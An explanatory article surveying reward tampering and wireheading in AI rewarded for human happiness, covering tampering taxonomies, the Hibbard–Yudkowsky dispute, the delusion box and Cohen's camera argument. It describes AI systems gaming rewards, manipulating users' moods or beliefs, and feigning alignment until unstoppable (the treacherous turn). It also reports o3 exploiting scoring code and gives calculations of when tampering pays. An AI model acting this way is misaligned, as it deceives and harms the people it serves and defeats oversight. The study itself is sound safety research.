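# Reward Tampering and Wireheading in AI Systems Rewarded for Human Happiness

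## How a machine can be rewarded for human happiness, and where the measurement can fail

Reward tampering is interference by an AI system with the process that produces its own reward. Developers train many systems by scoring what they do, and a system that can interfere with the scoring can raise its score without doing its task. When the task is to make people happy, developers can't measure success directly, so they score a proxy, which is something measurable that tends to accompany happiness, such as a smile or a five-star rating. A system may learn to produce the proxy without the happiness, either by tampering with the scoring machinery or by influencing the person whose happiness is being measured. Older writing calls this wireheading, after experiments in which rats sent electric current into their own brains.

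### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard version. Time runs in steps. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the action helps to determine the next state, and a number arrives. The number is the reward signal. The rule that turns information about the state into the number is the reward function, typically a program running on a nearby computer. The system has a rule of its own for choosing actions, its policy, which today is usually a neural network: a very large set of adjustable numbers. Over a run of m steps, training looks for the policy with the highest expected total

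R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ

where R₁ is the reward at the first step, and "expected" means averaged over the different ways things might turn out.

The task is not part of that sum, so the designer has to find a reward function that gives the highest total to a system that does the task. The standard framework assumes that the designer has found one. Everitt and colleagues question this assumption, so they distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer had in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the system actually receives.

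Suppose a camera films the face of a household assistant's user, and a program labels each image "smiling" or "not smiling". The assistant receives a reward of 1 when the label is "smiling" and 0 otherwise. Early in training it acts more or less at random. When it tells a joke and the user smiles, it receives a 1, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make jokes more likely in similar circumstances. When it vacuums at six in the morning, it receives a 0, and early vacuuming becomes rarer. After many thousands of rounds, the policy consists largely of actions that were followed by a 1 in the past.

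Past reward shaped this assistant, but this does not mean that reward is its goal or that anything in its network represents the camera or the score. The assistant will keep telling jokes if training stops and the camera is unplugged.

An assistant could also plan for future reward. It would use a model of the world, including the camera and the sorting program, to predict the numbers each course of action would produce, then choose the one with the highest predicted total. A system that works this way is a reward maximiser. On an ordinary day the two assistants may be impossible to tell apart, since both tell jokes. But if there is a framed photograph of the smiling user on the table, the planner can work out that holding it up to the lens will produce a long run of 1s, even if it has never tried. The assistant that acts from habit has no such reason to pick up the photograph. It would first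 have to hold it up by chance during training and be rewarded, after which the algorithm would strengthen that behaviour like any other habit.

Everitt and colleagues count anything that optimises a reward signal as a reinforcement learning agent, so their analysis fits the planner better. They leave open how much a system would need to understand before it could tamper, and remark that competence often comes before comprehension. Both descriptions can apply to the same system, because a network shaped by past reward might turn into a planner.

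### From a life to a number

Between the thing the designers care about and the thing that changes the assistant lies a chain of causes:

the person's life → the person's feeling → the expression on the face → the camera image → the reward function → the number → the update to the policy

The reward can fail to match a person's happiness even when nobody tampers with the measurement. People smile out of politeness and keep a straight face while enjoying a good book, and bad light can make a grimace look like a grin. Someone can also feel fine while an illness goes untreated.

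Some invented figures show why meddling would earn the assistant more reward than good service. Suppose the camera takes one image per second, and each image of a smile earns one point. A user who smiles for forty minutes a day earns the assistant 2,400 points, and excellent service might double that. A user who smiles through all sixteen waking hours earns it 57,600, and a photograph of a smile left in front of the lens for all twenty-four hours earns it 86,400. Other assumptions would give other numbers, but it is hard to find plausible ones under which good service scores higher than meddling.

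An assistant rewarded for making its user smile can fail without any tampering. Suppose the user has chest pains and needs a doctor, but the assistant tells jokes because a joke brings a smile sooner than a phone call to the surgery does. The amusement is real, the image is accurate and the program runs as written, but the designers chose a bad goal. This is specification gaming. Everitt and colleagues distinguish it from reward tampering because the system leaves the reward process alone. Reward hacking is the wider term for getting high reward in any way the designers did not intend, and it includes both.

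If the assistant puts a euphoric drug in the tea, the person's smile still comes from a feeling, but the feeling no longer has much to do with how their life is going. This is user tampering, in which the assistant changes the person whose reactions it is scored on. Electrodes on the cheek muscles would instead break the link between feeling and smile. Everitt and colleagues mention a possible case already in use, the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to get more "likes". They say that if this is true, and if the algorithms are meant to serve useful content, then existing systems already tamper with their reward process.

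Putting a photograph in front of the camera is input tampering, which gives the reward function false information without affecting the person. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. They also note a partial deterrent: if the system relies on the same sensor as the reward function, false input deprives it of information it needs. An assistant that covers the camera it steers by can't see where it is going, but a second camera for steering would remove this deterrent.

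Last, the assistant can ignore the face and the image and write 1 into the memory location where the program stores its result. This is reward-function tampering, which also includes rewriting the program and interfering with the feedback that trains it, since many reward functions are trained on human judgements. If the user has a button for "that was not a smile", hiding the button counts as tampering. The closest Everitt and colleagues come to a working example is a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. A capable agent could in principle use it to set the score directly. An agent with access to the code could also give itself more than one point per image. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, describes a program that raises its reward for the same action from one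 point to a million and ends up spending all its time on the rewards.

### Why the boundaries blur

A joke, a glass of wine, and a drug in the tea all change the user's mood by acting on the brain. The line between service and tampering depends on whether the designers meant to allow that kind of influence and whether the user would agree to it, since there is no physical point at which one becomes the other.

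The photograph case has the same difficulty, although it looks clearer. Everitt and colleagues observe that a camera shows whatever is in front of it, even a picture. The camera is working perfectly, but the photograph changes the relation between the image and the user's actual face, the one feature that matters for the task. Even that relation may vary to some extent, since it also changes whenever the assistant turns its head. So they define input tampering as a change *beyond the intended range of variation*, and they class it as a special variety of gaming, in which the system exploits the reward function through false input.

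Reward-function tampering also depends on intentions. On their account, nobody can identify it from the mathematics of states, actions and rewards alone. Someone must first specify which part of the world is the reward function and which conditions should hold, such as the system leaving the code alone and not dodging the user's corrections. The social media case doesn't fit neatly into their division between tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input, because a user whose clicks train the system could count as part of either one. User tampering has a separate name here because, when the reward stands for happiness, the user is both the measuring instrument and the person the system is meant to benefit.

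A safeguard against "tampering" needs a statement of which influences the designers wanted, in addition to a physical description. Such a statement is difficult to write for human moods.

### The rats and the word

In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist new to McGill University, set out to study an area of the midbrain that controls sleep. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, recounts what happened, largely in Olds's own words from 1956. In one rat the electrode missed its target and landed in a different nerve pathway. Olds gave the rat a mild shock through the electrode each time it went to corner A of a large box, and it kept going back there. The next day he drew it to corner B within five minutes by giving it a small shock for each step in that direction. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat on a T-shaped platform with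 mash in both arms, where it would receive a shock halfway down the right arm. The rat went right, stopped at the halfway point and never reached the food.

Later animals had a lever that switched on the current. The first of them pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current, the animal pressed the lever about seven more times and went to sleep. Olds and Peter Milner, then a graduate student in the same laboratory, published the discovery in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954).

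The story has become more extreme in later accounts. The 1956 account that Thompson quotes describes a hungry rat passing up a meal, but it also mentions several naps and reports no deaths. Yampolskiy writes that self-stimulation displaced all interest in food, water and sleep and led to early death. *What is wireheading*, an introductory article from AISafety.info, says that some of the rats pressed the button until they died of hunger or thirst.

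A rat that presses a lever to send current into its brain is not necessarily enjoying itself. GreaterWrong's *Wireheading*, a wiki article, notes some evidence that reward and pleasure are distinct, so the current might make an animal want more current without making it feel good. This distinction matters for any machine scored on human behaviour, because a user who keeps coming back to an assistant may be happy with it or may only be unable to stop.

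The word "wireheading" comes from fiction. In a 1969 Larry Niven story, later titled *Death by Ecstasy*, a detective investigates the death of a friend who apparently starved in a locked apartment while a device plugged into his head stimulated the pleasure centre of his brain. Niven calls people with this addiction wireheads, and his stories refer to the rat experiments. Two different accounts of the term's origin are therefore each partly right. Boing Boing's *Wireheading* (2020) traces the AI usage to Niven's novels, and Yampolskiy traces it to Olds and Milner.

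Writers on AI use "wireheading" in two senses that are easy to confuse. In one, a machine stimulates its own reward. Yampolskiy gives the historical example of Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. Eurisko rated each rule by how often it contributed to a good result. One rule that arose only looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, which earned it a very high rating. Lenat fixed this by moving the scoring code to where Eurisko could not modify it.

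In the other sense, a machine stimulates *us*. AISafety.info gives the thought experiment of a powerful AI with the goal "make humans happy" that pumps people full of heroin. Lenat's cure would not help here, because no one has changed the scoring code. The machine doesn't even need to be pursuing a score. If its goal is for people to feel pleasure, drugging them is a direct way to achieve it. The smile-rewarded assistant can combine the two senses, since it raises its own score by stimulating its user. Yampolskiy describes the same combination applied to all of humanity, with machines that make people perfectly content with the universe as it is and are rewarded for it.

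### What the dispute is about

Holding up the photograph would produce a high reward, but whether a trained assistant would ever do so depends on what training leads it to value, and opinions differ about that. If training on reward tends to produce planners that pursue the reward number itself, better planning leads towards tampering. An assistant that instead comes to value jokes, tidy rooms and company will get better at obtaining those as its planning improves. According to AISafety.info, proponents of shard theory, who see a trained system's values as many separate preferences tied to particular situations, think a machine is unlikely to wirehead itself.

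If a system does pursue the reward number itself, tampering becomes an instrumental goal, something it pursues because it helps to bring about something else. Everitt and colleagues give two conditions for this. The system must be able to cause the event, and the event must raise its observed reward. Builders can try to remove either condition. Isolating or encrypting the reward process targets the system's ability to tamper, but Everitt and colleagues do not expect such defences to hold indefinitely as systems become more capable. They prefer to remove the incentive, using formal models of agents that would gain nothing by tampering. A design that removes the incentive in a formal model may not remove it from a trained network.

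Even if the camera and memory were fully secure, the assistant would still be rewarded for a person's feelings, which it can influence all day. Some would respond with a better measure of happiness. Others would stop rewarding the machine for each smile and have it treat smiles as evidence of what the person wants. The most sceptical doubt that feelings can serve as a measure at all once the machine can shape them, since the user's smiles next year will partly result from what the assistant does this year.

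## The view that an intelligent machine can be taught to recognise happiness and serve it

If counting smiles is too crude, the obvious remedy is to build a machine that recognises happiness properly. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed this in 2001 and spent years defending it against Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). In 2012 Hibbard announced that the proposal contained a different error from the one Yudkowsky had made famous.

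### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) expected machines far more intelligent than people within about a century. He did not think rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which forbid a robot to harm anyone, would make these machines safe, because laws are ambiguous and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He preferred to start from learning. In animals, eating, pain and danger reinforce some behaviours and discourage others. He wanted a machine's behaviour to be reinforced by love for all humans, meaning a desire that they be happy and prosper.

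Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then wire the recogniser into a more intelligent machine as its source of reward. Signs of happiness would reinforce whatever that machine had just done, and signs of unhappiness would discourage it. The recogniser is the reward function, and because it is hard-wired, the machine's later learning does not change it.

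Hibbard wanted a machine's reward to depend on more than a count of smiles. Investors already used learning machines to forecast securities prices, so he reasoned that a machine could learn to forecast human happiness and be rewarded according to that forecast. Forecasts of health and wealth could also serve as rewards. A machine rewarded for predicted health, for example, would call a doctor for a user with chest pains.

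Hibbard also warned against reducing the machine's values to one number, such as average happiness. If three people score 8, 7 and 3 out of ten, the average is 6, but if the unhappiest person dies, it rises to 7.5. He wanted the machine to be like a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where it is needed. He thought it should have no interests of its own, because people could never follow its reasoning well enough to resolve a conflict between its interests and theirs.

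### Would it count tiny faces as smiles?

Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list in May 2003. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes him as saying that "euphoride", an imaginary drug, would satisfy the proposed goal, and so would quintillions of microscopic mannequins. These are separate problems. The recogniser is wrong to give the mannequins a high score, because they aren't people. A drugged person does show every sign of happiness, so in that case the recogniser is correct and the problem is how the machine produced those signs.

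In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter drafted in 2006 and published in 2008, Yudkowsky asked whether a network that had learned to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones would put a tiny picture of a smiley-face in the same class as a real smile. If it would, a sufficiently powerful machine might fill the galaxy with such pictures.

Yudkowsky supported this with a story about the US Army. Researchers train a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then sorts another 100 photographs perfectly. The Pentagon tries it and finds that it does no better than chance. All the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. He admits that the story may not be true.

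Hibbard (2006) complained that he had never proposed a network like the Army's. He wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that reads faces better than people do, and that pictures of smileys would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by describing a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet unable to distinguish a smiley from a face.

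Yudkowsky (2006), in an email to the same list, answered that distinguishing two things is different from classifying them as someone else would wish. Any computer can establish that two images differ by comparing their pixels, but the images don't determine whether both should count as "smile". Suppose the training set labels smiles as positive and frowns, cats, boats and cars as negative. "A human face with the corners of its mouth turned up" fits every label, and so does "two dots above an upward curve". The two rules give different results only for things outside the training set, such as a smiley-face built from molecules.

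In *Magical Categories*, a later essay on the same dispute, Yudkowsky puts numbers on this. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, each on or off, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A category is a decision to let each of those images in or keep it out, which makes

2^(2^65,536)

possible categories. Each labelled example halves the number still in play. A million examples therefore reduce the exponent, 2^65,536, by one million, which makes no practical difference to a number of that size. The way the learning algorithm generalises decides which of the surviving categories the system adopts. A network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake about the tanks, Yudkowsky told Hibbard, given the same photographs.

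He argues that people exclude the molecular smiley because they know what they wanted the category for. For another purpose, such as sorting paintings, someone might say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. New technology also creates cases that the old examples don't cover. Pictures of the living and the dead in ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether to switch off the life support of Terri Schiavo, an American patient with severe brain damage, because nobody in ancient Greece faced that choice.

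The arithmetic shows that labelled examples alone never determine a category, but it doesn't show that a machine is likely to mistake tiny smiley faces for happy people, since learning algorithms strongly favour some categories over others. One reader of *Magical Categories* called the smiley example far less plausible than the tank story. Another suggested that forming reliable, deep abstractions may be the key to intelligence, in which case a very capable learner ought to have a good concept of a happy person. Hibbard's charge of contradiction rests on the same idea. But a good concept somewhere in the machine doesn't prevent the mistake if the reward comes from a different and cruder one, and his 2001 design fixes the recogniser before the more intelligent machine starts to learn.

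Hibbard had already revised that part in a 2004 paper, which proposed that the machine should keep learning to recognise happiness. One set of processes would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, rewarded by agreement from the currently recognised humans. Another would learn behaviour, rewarded by the happiness that the first set recognised. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because the machine could now fill space with molecular speakers that signal approval. The circularity is also a worry, because if the recogniser once accepts something that isn't human, that thing's agreement helps determine what counts as human next.

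Hibbard then asked Yudkowsky to attack a better version of the idea. This machine would recognise people as accurately as any human does, score the dead as maximally unhappy so that killing unhappy people never raises its score, give unhappiness more weight than happiness, and model what makes each person happy over the long term. Yudkowsky dismissed the list as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. He missed an opportunity, because a machine built to this specification would have no reason to make tiny faces but might still do something terrible to people.

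### Changing the people instead

At the end of *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky grants Hibbard a recogniser that classifies smiles exactly as Hibbard would. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it appears to work. Once it has its own nanotechnology, it wires human faces into permanent smiles and starts copying them. A reader pointed out that smiles from a few contented programmers would be trivial compared with what the machine could collect later. If the machine could see that far ahead, its main reason for behaving well early on would be to mislead them.

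Hibbard had answered the drug version of this objection in 2003. He wrote that an intelligent mind predicts the long-term effects of its actions. It will learn that human happiness goes with a loving family, enough food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and that unhappiness goes with loneliness, poor health and drug addiction. A baby loves its mother for her warmth and milk, and this simple attachment grows much richer as the baby learns about her. Hibbard said that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, and that he had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

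This is a fair reply to the worry that a machine would pursue only the next smile. Ordinary drugs do tend to make people miserable in the end, and a machine rewarded for happiness over decades would take that into account. The reply is weaker against a drug with no bad after-effects. In the example of his wife, he also assumes what he needs to show, which is that a machine rewarded for the sound of her voice would come to care about her. He already cares about her and hears her voice as a sign of how she is.

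In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) gives up this part of the proposal. By 2008 he had restated the goal as people's "long-term life satisfaction", but he now writes that a machine with this goal would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He describes the error as an instance of a general problem with reinforcement learning that Marcus Hutter set out in a 2005 book and Daniel Dewey in a later paper. He still rejects the claim about tiny smiling faces, but calls it moot now that he has admitted the true error.

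An invented case shows why this is a more serious problem than the tiny faces. A pianist will be satisfied with her life only if she plays in the great concert halls. Getting her there would take the machine years of lessons and a lot of luck, while removing her ambition might take an afternoon. If the machine removes it, she truthfully tells anyone who asks that she is content, and she remains so until she dies. The recogniser's output and the forecast are both correct. She isn't addicted to anything, and she may have friends and meaningful work.

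This is user tampering, and a more accurate recogniser won't prevent it, because the reward already tracks her satisfaction perfectly. Better forecasting, if anything, makes the problem worse, because the machine can predict which changes to her will last. Asking her whether she minds doesn't solve it either, because her answer depends on whether the machine asks before or after the change, a problem with its own formal literature. Hibbard's replacement design, which defines the goal over the machine's beliefs about the world, is one of the attempts to remove the incentive to tamper.

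### From "make us smile" to "make us happy"

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and has to turn that wish into a final goal, one the system pursues for its own sake. Bostrom tries several wordings, which a summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) covers in order.

Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a machine achieves its goal as written, but in a way the programmer never considered and would have rejected. For example, a machine given the goal "make us smile" paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a beaming grin. When the programmer adds "without directly interfering with our facial muscles", the machine stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. The programmer then changes the goal to "make us happy", and the machine implants electrodes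 in the brain's pleasure centres.

The ban on touching the muscles rules out only one method, so the machine finds another. Changing the target from "smile" to "happy" is more ambitious, because it replaces the expression with the feeling behind it. Hibbard's "life satisfaction" is a further step, to the person's judgement of how their life is going. A sufficiently capable machine can act directly on all three.

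Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, reasonably objects that finding solutions its designers did not intend is one of the main reasons for using AI. People are glad when a program finds a cheaper delivery route that no dispatcher had thought of. A method isn't wrong just because it is unforeseen, and banning all unforeseen methods would lose much of the benefit. The programmer needs the machine to tell surprises that people would welcome from those that would horrify them, which again depends on what people want.

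### Would it notice the mistake?

Richard Loosemore of Wells College thought all scenarios of this kind incoherent. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) criticises the idea of a machine that pursues human happiness by rewiring everybody's brain so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. He argues that we would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, so it is odd to call a machine superintelligent if it reaches the same conclusion.

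Loosemore argues that a machine able to overpower humanity would have to understand its own limitations. It would know that abstract concepts such as happiness have imprecise boundaries, that its probabilities can be wrong, and that it sometimes has to stop a search early. If its programmers told it that its plan conflicted violently with what they intended and must have resulted from a design error, a machine that carried on anyway would be treating its conclusion as certain despite knowing that its conclusions can be wrong. Loosemore calls this built-in certainty the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". In the longer version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he adds that a machine capable of ignoring so large an inconsistency would have ignored others while it was developing, and would never have become superintelligent.

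A reader of the longer version replied with an example. Programmers want benevolence but write a rule, B001, that fails to capture it, when a different rule, B002, would have been right. The machine is clever enough to work this out, but the reader asked why it would rewrite itself to maximise B002 when it was built to maximise B001. Loosemore answered that the reader was reciting the standard position, which his essay had already demolished.

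That doesn't answer the objection. A machine that knows it is fallible has grounds to re-examine its beliefs, but it could check them repeatedly and still correctly conclude both that "this plan will maximise B001" and that "my programmers would hate this plan". The programmers' protest is excellent evidence about what they meant, but it counts against the plan only if the machine's goal refers to what they meant. Similarly, sexual desire evolved because it led to offspring, but people who learn this go on using contraception without contradicting themselves.

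Bostrom draws the same distinction. He writes that the AI may well understand that the programmers did not have electrodes in mind, but its goal is to make people happy, and it will take an interest in what the programmers meant only so far as that helps. It might study their intentions so that it can pretend to share them until nobody can stop it. According to the IEET summary, this "treacherous turn" has significant epistemic consequences. If a deceptive machine would also behave well, people learn very little from observing good behaviour, and the hypothesis becomes hard to test.

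Loosemore's argument about design is stronger. Engineers don't have to build a machine around one isolated formula, and they could include code that compares each plan with the programmers' stated intentions. Yudkowsky had called such checking an extremely good idea in a 2011 paper, but he added that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that must consult its programmers before acting would rewire them before consulting them. The two are discussing different designs, since Yudkowsky's machine maximises approval while Loosemore's must get permission before it acts. The permission rule blocks the rewiring if someone can specify which actions require permission and what counts as a freely given answer.

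He also blames the scenarios on the assumption that an intelligent machine would be a rigid logical engine with an explicit goal statement. He thinks a mind made of many small units that settle jointly under many weak constraints would let context temper everything it did. He says the roughly seven billion human minds work this way, and that there are no working examples of the logical kind. Today's language models, which are neural networks trained largely on text, are much closer to the design he favoured than to the one he attacked, so their behaviour is a reasonable test of his optimism.

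Current language models lend considerable support to Hibbard's view that a machine can learn to recognise happiness. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests of understanding and managing emotions. The models averaged 81 per cent correct, against 56 per cent for people. Any current chatbot can explain why a paralysed grin isn't happiness, so it is no longer plausible that a machine able to take over the world would fail to grasp the difference. These results don't refute Yudkowsky's narrower point, because answering ordinary test questions is much easier for a recogniser than withstanding a planner that searches for whatever the recogniser will score most highly.

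The ability to recognise people's intentions is not enough to make a system act on them. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes raised its score on programming tasks by exploiting the scoring code instead of doing the work. When METR's researchers asked it ten times whether one such solution followed the user's intentions, it answered no every time. The model is a neural network with no hard-wired doctrine of its own infallibility, and it could say what the user meant, but it had done something else. It did not cheat in most attempts, and its later answers don't reveal what it was computing when it did.

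## The view that a capable reward maximiser will take control of its reward

Since 2011, several theorists have argued that a capable enough reward maximiser will take control of its reward, however well its designers measure happiness. Even a perfect recogniser of happiness depends on cameras, wires and memory to deliver the reward. The machine may be able to alter these, and a reward maximiser gains by doing so.

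### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a device that sits between an agent and its world. They called it the delusion box. At each step the agent chooses an action and also a program, d, for the box to run. The world responds to the action with an observation oᵉ, and the agent receives

o = d(oᵉ)

Initially, d passes every observation through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with a program that turns any observation into any other. For example, an assistant that holds a photograph up to its own camera has a crude delusion box.

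Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised agents would use the box. All four resemble AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of a perfect general learner. AIXI considers every computable world consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected value. No real computer could run any of these agents. The four differ mainly in what they value.

The reinforcement-learning agent values the reward number that arrives as part of each observation, so it programs the box to report 1, the maximum, at every step. Let P be its credence that it has a delusion box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using one. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most 1 − P(1 − r̄), a generous figure, since it supposes that honest work earns the full 1 if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

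P > 1/(2 − r̄)

For an agent that earns 0.6 honestly, this is about 0.71. It may well start sooner.

The goal-seeking agent scores once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal. It prefers to score early, so it has the box produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. The prediction-seeking agent scores whenever it guesses its next observation correctly, so it replaces its observations of the complicated world with a monotonous signal.

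Only the knowledge-seeking agent would not keep using the box. It values observations that rule out possible worlds, and a signal it wrote itself can't do that. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence. However, they offer arguments rather than strict proofs, and their argument about this agent covers only a version that already knows how its world works. The agent would also be an odd choice for making people happy, because being curious about people doesn't make it care how they feel.

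Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers the delusion box a precise analogue of Olds and Milner's rat experiment when the agent learns from reward. The parallel is looser for the other agents, which have no reward signal. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of this family of agents, includes a grid world with one special tile. An agent that steps on it can replace all its later rewards with the largest number feasible in the programming language, about 10¹⁶, which is far more than it could earn by following the rules.

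In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) argued that, in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. People's goals are different, so a very intelligent agent of this kind will often act in ways that conflict with them. Even if designers give reward only for good work, that work is just one of several ways to get reward, and the agent has no reason to prefer it once it finds an easier one. Dewey wanted to replace reward maximisers with agents that learn what to value from evidence.

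In an online discussion that Tyler (2011) opened under the title of Dewey's paper, Curt Welch objected that the replacement has the same flaw, because any machine that acts on values needs hardware to calculate them, and a clever enough machine could tamper with that hardware. The hardware is vulnerable, as Welch says, but an agent has a motive to tamper with it only if the agent maximises the future output of the calculation, as a reward maximiser does by definition. A chess program, for example, calculates how good a position is without trying to make its evaluation routine print large numbers.

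### The magic box and the camera

Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent had explored enough to suspect that it had a delusion box. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) explain how this suspicion would arise and why an agent would act on it.

Their thought experiment starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, showing how good the world is. The number is always right, which rules out the mistakes about smiley-faces that Yudkowsky worried about. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent doesn't know in advance how the world works, so it has to learn how its actions affect the reward.

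Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, explained the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. The *distal* hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, while the *proximal* hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. "Distal" means far from the agent's own computation and "proximal" means near it.

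Ordinary experience doesn't help the agent tell the two hypotheses apart, because the box and the camera image always show the same number. If the box shows 0.7, the camera records 0.7 and the reward is 0.7, which fits both hypotheses however often it happens. To test them, the agent has to make the two numbers differ. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and his co-author suggest it could do this by putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it between the box and the lens. The box still shows 0.7, but the camera records 1 and the reward is 1. This rules out the distal hypothesis, so the agent starts maximising the number the camera records.

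The test could only have had this result, because the reward physically travels through the camera. Cohen and colleagues describe this as the difference between a message and what it refers to. People send a large reward to tell the agent that something in the world satisfies them, but the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

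The household assistant faces the same ambiguity, with more steps between the user's happiness and the recorded reward. Its rewards fit equally well with the hypotheses that what counts is the user's happiness, the user's face, the camera image, or the number in memory. University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a news item about the paper, describes an agent that glues a printed photograph of a smiling person onto its camera. Cohen is fairly relaxed about an agent that settles on the distal hypothesis, that the user's happiness counts. He thinks that maximising a person's satisfaction, though not quite what we want, would at least require a pretty good world. The example of the pianist who loses her ambition and is content ever after is a reason to doubt that.

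An interviewer asked whether designers could show the agent some covered-camera cases during training and mark them as invalid. Cohen imagined a button that people press to cancel a false reward. The proximal hypothesis then becomes "what the camera sees, as long as nobody presses the button", which still fits all the data. This hypothesis is a little more complicated than the original, and he thought it worth studying whether many such complications could add up to a strong bias against it.

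Cohen also dislikes the term "specification gaming" for this failure because it suggests that a more careful choice of reward would have prevented it, when the magic box already reports exactly the right thing. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) similarly distinguishes ordinary reward hacking, which calls for better-specified rewards, from wireheading, which calls for designs that prevent agents from gaining control of their reward signals.

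### What one photograph is worth

An agent that can test a hypothesis may still expect more reward from doing something else. Suppose the assistant earns an average reward of 0.6 per step by honest service and has T steps left. It assigns probability q to the hypothesis that only the camera image determines its reward. Under the alternative hypothesis, a photograph earns nothing.

The assistant shows the camera a photograph for one step. If only the image counts, it receives 1, leaves the photograph where it is, and collects T points in all. Otherwise it receives 0 for that step, returns to honest service, and collects 0.6(T − 1). Without the test it would have collected 0.6T. The expected change is therefore

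qT + (1 − q) × 0.6(T − 1) − 0.6T = q(0.4T + 0.6) − 0.6

The test breaks even when q = 0.6/(0.4T + 0.6). With one step left, that is 0.6, because the assistant has no time to use what it learns. With ten steps left, it is about 0.13. With 1,000 steps left, it is about 0.0015, so a suspicion of about one in 670 is enough to justify the test. The threshold falls because a failed test loses 0.6 regardless of T, while the gain from a successful test grows with T.

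This assumes that the assistant can get a photograph in front of the lens, that one step is enough to tell whether only the image counts, and that nobody punishes the test. If the rewards are noisy, the assistant may need several tests and lose reward on each. Punishment matters far more than noise. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the user notices and permanently switches the assistant off straight after the test, the break-even credence with 1,000 steps left rises from 0.0015 to about 0.017. If the chance of a permanent switch-off is above roughly 40 per cent, the test lowers expected reward even for an assistant that is certain only the image counts.

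The calculation also assumes that the assistant averages over its hypotheses. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) compares an agent that does this with a pessimistic one. The averaging agent benefits from experimenting with wireheading because it can change its strategy according to the result. A sufficiently pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst forecast among the hypotheses it still finds plausible. Its worst forecast for the photograph is a loss of 0.6, so it doesn't run the test, no matter how many steps are left.

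### The six assumptions

Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that uncertainty about the future is moved into the argument's six assumptions. Four lead to the photograph, and the other two lead from there to catastrophe.

The first assumption is that an advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do. Cohen gives the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty tries at each. To do well, it must quickly work out what scores points in each new game. He accepts that a system might do a narrow task well without such reasoning. For broader systems, Richens, Everitt and Abel proved in *General agents need world models* (2025) that any agent able to generalise to goals that take many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. That supports part of the assumption, but a model can predict rooms and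 people without including a hypothesis about where reward comes from.

The second assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. It wouldn't test a one-in-a-billion hypothesis with only five rewards left to earn, but it would test a plausible one if the test sacrificed little reward and the agent had a long future ahead. Cohen's own pessimistic agent violates this assumption by design, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it unless somebody deliberately builds one that doesn't.

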